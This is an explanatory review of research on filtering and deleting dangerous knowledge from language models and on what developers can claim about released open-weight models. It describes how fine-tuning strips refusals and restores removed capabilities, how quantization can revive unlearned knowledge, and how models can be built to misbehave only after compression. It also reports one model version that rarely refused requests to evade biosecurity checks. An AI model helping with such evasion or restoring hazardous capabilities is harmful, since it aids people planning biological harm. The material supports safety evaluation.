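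The "adapters" row shows results for a simpler alternative, in which the researchers pretrained a model without the sensitive topics and then trained a separate set of small added matrices on each topic. This removed the topics more thoroughly, but the core model was weaker, with a ratio of 0.84 on general stories compared with 0.94 for GRAM.

On the realistic subjects, using models with 800 million weights, GRAM and the adapters performed about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning again mostly reversed the unlearning. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, around a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say the test represents someone with limited resources, and they expect more data to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

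GRAM had a clear advantage when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabeled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters, which have to treat unlabeled text as harmless. GRAM's ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering. Absorption would also explain GRAM's advantage here, although Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

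Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Both filtering and GRAM became more effective at removal as the models grew, and their results stayed similar. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which can be learned from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge.

Larger models also relearned less from fine-tuning, partly because the test was relatively weaker for them. The half-million tokens equaled about a fifth of the smallest model's text on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. The researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, they also changed how GRAM combines updates, which made the model better at virology with its module on than the trend predicted.

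### Why deletion works here

In an ordinary model, knowledge of a subject is spread over weights that are also used for other things. Someone who prunes the model after training has to find those weights, and the ones that remain often hold enough knowledge for the skill to be recovered. With SGTM, the developer already knows which weights to delete, having chosen in advance which ones the labeled text could change. The other weights can learn the subject only from unlabeled text, from related subjects, or indirectly, through the reserved weights' influence on how the network processes unlabeled text. After the deletion, little knowledge of the subject remains, so fine-tuning has to teach most of it again.

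Ordinary pruning also tends to damage other abilities, because they used the deleted neurons too. SGTM and GRAM prepare for this by training the network to work without the parts that will be deleted. In Michaud and colleagues' small networks, too, pruning reliably removed a skill only after extra training had cleared the unneeded neurons.

How the removable part is built seems to matter little. Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules out of low-rank adapters instead of neurons and got nearly the same results. When they gradually increased a module's contribution from zero, the model's ability in the module's subject rose to the ordinary level while its general ability stayed the same. This suggests that the module holds most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

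GRAM's separation is less strict than SGTM's, because its core also learns from sensitive text, about half the time in the main experiments. This improves the core's general ability but makes removing a module less effective. In tests on the children's stories, when the core never learned from the sensitive topics, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69, and 0.78 after fine-tuning. When it always did, these ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97, so deletion achieved very little, while general ability rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

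The same conflict affects a developer who wants to keep the full model for trusted users. With SGTM's main settings, the reserved weights were trained so inefficiently that the model, before the deletion, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Looser settings reduced that figure to 30%, but the model then kept more biology knowledge after the deletion than a model trained on filtered data.

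For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module from the files. Switching it off only hides the capability, since anyone with the weights could switch the module back on.

### Limits of the evidence

All of these experiments use stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. The WMDP questions are the closest, and O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on them, as did Rosati and colleagues. The other language-model studies removed medicine, Wikipedia's biology articles, Spanish, story topics or published research, and judged success mainly by how well the model predicted text. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. A model that predicts virology papers badly is probably less useful to someone planning harm, but nobody has measured by how much.

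The models are also small by current standards. The largest had 6.9 billion weights for filtering, 5 billion for GRAM and 254 million for SGTM. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. The trends with size are favorable, but the experiments stop far short of the largest models, which are the most likely to learn from a few stray examples.

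Filtering seems to remove facts better than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering can remove a scientific fact because models learn it from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime.

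The developer also has to choose the target before training. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model must retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. Adding more modules in advance helps only partly. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of story topics with their own module from 4 to 20, keeping the total amount of text for those topics fixed, the model still worked well but removal became somewhat less complete. Some targets may be impossible to separate. For example, making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a weapon.

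## What developers can claim about a released model

A company about to release a large model rarely has a reference model to compare it with, as the filtering experiments did, but it must still decide what it can claim about the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. Before the release, its researchers estimated how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's conclusions.

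### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. They mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they added expert material and trained the model to search the web. They also trained it on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so they had to measure progress with other exams.

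OpenAI's standard was its *High* level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below High, so the researchers used it for comparison, along with three open-weight models from other companies.

The biology results show that a released model's score can be a poor measure of what the model can do after fine-tuning. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on examples made for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower than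 o3 on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's paper implies that hints helped, but its model card states that they did not.

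OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

The first conclusion describes how far one well-funded attempt got, and the second compares the model with others that anyone could already download. Neither amounts to a claim that dangerous capabilities were removed. Wallace and colleagues describe gpt-oss as generally very capable at answering written questions about biology.

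The limit also applies only to the methods they tried. They used fairly little data and simple tools, and suggest that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did. Later attackers may have better methods, and the published weights will still be available to them.

The comparison with other open-weight models is stronger in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But they also point out that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little to the one before, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

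### What the data filter did

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and had cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

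This result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter removed nearly all of the hazardous documents it was built to find, whereas a model may still learn most of what a large collection contains from half of it. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also mean attackers would gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text. That inference is weak, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in many other ways, and nobody trained gpt-oss on the missing text to test it.

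### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, questioned the researchers for an hour, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors and built a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used and that were not available online.

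OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model produce several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from repeating it everywhere. In the cybersecurity experiments, no such addition to the main training raised scores by more than four points.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop one test of laboratory troubleshooting from its thresholds because it covered real problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave information no other test did.
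- They wanted a calculation that took closed models' refusals into account, to show how far an open model could fill the gaps that those refusals leave. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests, so the calculation would reveal little.

The third reply is reasonable up to a point, but it also shows a weakness in the tests. If closed models freely answer the stand-in questions, those questions can't measure how much an attacker gains from a model that answers the truly dangerous ones.

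### Claims about later models

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organizations and a worst-case fine-tuning study. The company concluded, much as OpenAI did in its second claim, that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

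Thinking Machines did not claim to have removed any dangerous knowledge. It said that whether filtered data or later training can reduce capabilities that depend on such knowledge is open research, "rather than an established solution". It was more cautious with its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced in November that customers could first use and fine-tune the model on the company's servers. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing.

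When users can reach a model only through an interface, the evidence concerns its safeguards more than missing abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one closed OpenAI model. One version had no biological safeguards, one lacked only the separate programs that screen requests and answers for biological risks, and others had the full protection that customers would get. The model was highly capable in biology. With the screening programs switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The fully protected versions had refused them from the start.

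OpenAI could make that correction because it controlled the only copies of the model. It had about three weeks between giving SecureBio access and releasing the model, and could have made further changes after the release. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old version can keep using it.

### The premises of a removal claim

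A developer who says "this model lacks the capability" is making a stronger claim than either company did. The claim rests on five premises:

1. The model scores low on good tests of the capability.
2. The tested model is the released one, stored at the same precision.
3. Nobody outside the company can change the weights, or the changes people could make would not bring the capability back.
4. Regaining the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.
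5. Users can't supply the missing information from outside.

**A low score** is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the tester has ruled out refusal, as the zero on the biological questions shows. A developer can do this for an open-weight or closed model by testing a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model, but they need the company's help with a closed one. Written answers and practical tasks give better evidence than multiple-choice questions.

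Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the released model, though they describe the two as similar in capability. The difference is probably small, but SecureBio has seen a model's refusals change a great deal in the last weeks before release.

Numerical precision also matters, because rounding weights to four bits has restored most of the forgotten knowledge in some unlearned models. OpenAI reduced this problem by doing the later stages of training with most of the weights already in the release format of 4.25 bits per weight. The published model is therefore not a rounded copy of one trained at higher precision. Inkling comes in several formats, including eight-bit and four-bit versions (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*), so a claim about it would need results for each.

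Users also make their own compressed versions of open-weight models. A developer can't test them all, but can test the common compression methods and state which ones the claim covers. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has a further reason to test it after compression, because *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) and *All-in-One* (2026) show that people can build models that behave well until a user prunes or quantizes them. A company that serves its model through an interface chooses the format itself, but it should repeat its tests if it switches to a more compressed version.

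**Changes to the weights.** If a model is available only through an interface, this premise depends on whether the company can prevent theft of the weights and on what it allows customers to do. If customers can fine-tune the model, as they can with Inkling 2 Small, the company has to check each customer's training data or retest the fine-tuned model. For an open-weight model, the evidence has to come from trying to restore the capability in varied ways. OpenAI's tests used far more computing power and expertise than most published relearning tests, but they relied mainly on one method.

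**Relearning effort.** Developers can support the premise about relearning effort only by comparing the released model with a reference model, and OpenAI had none for gpt-oss. OpenAI found that a large effort did not produce a High capability, which may matter more for safety, but this doesn't show whether the biology capability that appeared after fine-tuning was new or had been there all along. A company could train pairs of small models at several sizes, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and argue from the trend with size. This evidence would be indirect, and it would be weaker for larger released models.

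Whether compression or pruning removes a dangerous capability or only hides it matters less if the model is securely behind an interface, because nobody outside the company can retrain it. The company could then truthfully say that users can't reach the capability, but that wouldn't mean the capability had been removed.

Bogen and colleagues stress that a user can supply the forgotten information in the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as though it had never been removed. They also describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs only an explanation of one difficult step. A model with no knowledge of the recipe could still provide that explanation.

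Web access has a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology model's improvement to the fact that it no longer refused requests and to its browsing tool, so part of its measured ability came from pages it looked up. A company can filter the prompts and search results that reach a model on its own servers, but not those that reach a downloaded copy, so developers should test open-weight models with documents and a search tool supplied. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models failed the easier version of this test, in which the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

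For an open-weight model, the fifth premise is probably the hardest to establish, because any generally capable model can read text that users supply. A developer could drop that premise and claim only that the model's weights do not contain certain knowledge. Filtering experiments come close to supporting this narrower claim for small models.

### Rules on modified models

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

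Compression would almost never meet this criterion, since rounding or deleting weights involves little or no training. Restoring a dangerous capability would rarely meet it either. O'Brien and colleagues' long relearning run used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, or roughly 1/600 of the threshold. The relearning experiments suggest that computing power, though a convenient measure of how much work a company has put into a model, is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change has made the model.

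That leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. In its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, the EU asks companies with the most capable models to test them using methods, including fine-tuning, that match what realistic misusers could do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on much the same principle.

A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, addressed models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its definition covered such models even if safeguards kept users from reaching that capability. Under that wording, the definition would still have covered a model if unlearning had only hidden the capability.

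Other official texts have been more optimistic about unlearning. The interim scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, stated that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that could help people make weapons. "Suppress" is a safer word than "remove", given the results for RMU, an unlearning method published that year for this purpose.

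### Raising the cost without removing the capability

Bogen and colleagues also argue that removal applies to particular pieces of training data, whereas a dangerous ability often comes from combining harmless ones. A model could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and nobody would want to remove all high-school chemistry. They warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalize that makes a model useful also lets it do X in another way. They doubt that better techniques will solve this soon.

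The experiments on filtering and removable modules partly counter this argument, since they made models worse at some subjects with little harm to other abilities. But the argument still holds for abilities that draw on widely shared knowledge, and the filtering experiments did not test whether a very capable model could work out the missing facts.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts at unlearning, given the aim of the particular law, and accept that results will be imperfect. They also think people often care more about what a model produces than about what its weights contain. A company that serves a model through an interface can filter its output, but an open-weight model has no such filters unless the people who run it add them.

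A defender of unlearning can also argue that a safeguard is worth having if it makes misuse harder, even if the knowledge remains in the model. Rosati and colleagues, who proved that a skilled attacker can undo a broad class of defenses against relearning, still see a use for such defenses where nobody is deliberately attacking the model. Slower relearning can prevent accidents, such as a customer's harmless fine-tuning bringing back hazardous knowledge, and can help a developer show that it acted responsibly. They think a different kind of method is needed to stop a determined attacker.

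Making a dangerous capability harder to recover gives more protection when every attacker has to do the work. With a closed model, each attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the company can watch for attempts and respond. With an open-weight model, one person can do the work and publish the result. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already released "uncensored" versions of many open models, which others can download without knowing how to make them. A defense that takes 100 hours of expert work to undo may therefore delay the first attacker by 100 hours and later attackers only by the time it takes to download a file. The protection could last longer against a version trained specifically for biological weapons, because people may be less willing to share it and hosting sites may remove it.

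Delaying a release can still be useful if others use the time to prepare. Thinking Machines argues for releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access and access for vetted defenders, so that organizations can repair weaknesses before the weights become public. It adds that a model too risky to release today may become safer to release as defenses improve. This argument is more convincing for cybersecurity, where programmers can fix a flaw once they know about it, than for biology, where new vaccines and better screening usually take much longer.

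A developer who relies on this argument should give figures for the text, computing power and skill it took to restore the capability, and list the methods the testers tried. "We used these resources and did not reach that level" is a claim that others can check and try to beat. OpenAI came fairly close to making such a claim for gpt-oss, although it specified the attacker's budget only as seven figures. Claiming "We removed the capability" would require all five premises, and nobody has published evidence for all of them for a large open-weight model.
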